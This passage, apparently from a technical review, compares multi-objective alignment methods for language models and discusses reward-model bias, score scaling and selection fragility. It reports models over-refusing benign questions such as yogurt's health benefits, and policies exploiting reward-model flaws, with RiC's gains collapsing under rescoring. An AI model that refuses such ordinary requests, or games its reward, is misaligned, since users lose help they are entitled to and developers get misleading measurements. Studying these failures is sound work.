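Agnihotri's own method, MOPO, maximises one objective with minimums for the others, like the extension step in C-MORL. It takes no preference as input and needs a separate training run for each choice of minimums, so it builds a policy set. In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model, the better of its two versions scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. This dominated RiC's (0.25, 0.15, 0.11). It didn't dominate the (0.31, 0.17, 0.23) of PARM, another conditioned method,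 because PARM scored higher for harmlessness. The test reports each conditioned method only at its highest-scoring preference, so it can't show how many users would have got dominated results.

### When the reward models are wrong

Both designs depend on reward models, and scoring more answers with the same reward model doesn't remove any bias it has. The measurement noise in a robot task, by contrast, averages out over more episodes.

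On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, Lee and colleagues found that models given a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model penalised them. The flaw affected every method. When Lee and colleagues rescored all the existing answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead but RiC's front collapsed, which suggests that RiC had learned the quirks of its original reward models.

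A reward model's scale can also distort the effect of the weights. Karmakar and colleagues prove that an objective's influence on the choice between candidates is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. If the standard deviation is 2 for harmlessness scores and 0.5 for helpfulness scores, equal weights act like 80% on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness. Swiss-Knife corrects this by rescaling each objective's scores within each group of candidates. But if all seven candidates in a group are almost equally safe, rescaling makes trivial differences in safety count as much as large differences in helpfulness.

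They also show that always taking the highest score is fragile, because a tiny error can reverse the choice when two candidates are nearly tied. The user need not lose much when this happens, since the loss is at most twice the error, as with noisy measurements of stored policies. The serious errors are the large ones, which occur when training has produced answers that the reward model greatly overrates.

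Large errors in the reward model weaken one of the main advantages of a policy set, which is that adding a policy can't make any user worse off if returns are measured correctly. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model will have a high measured return, so the selection rule will give it to users who would have been better off with another policy in the set. A conditioned policy can learn the same exploit during training and apply it across many preferences.

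Correcting a known error is easier with a policy set. The developer can rescore each stored policy's answers with a better reward model or human judges, and the selection rule will use the new scores without retraining. With a conditioned policy, new scores don't affect users until the developer retrains the policy or starts choosing its inputs based on measured results.
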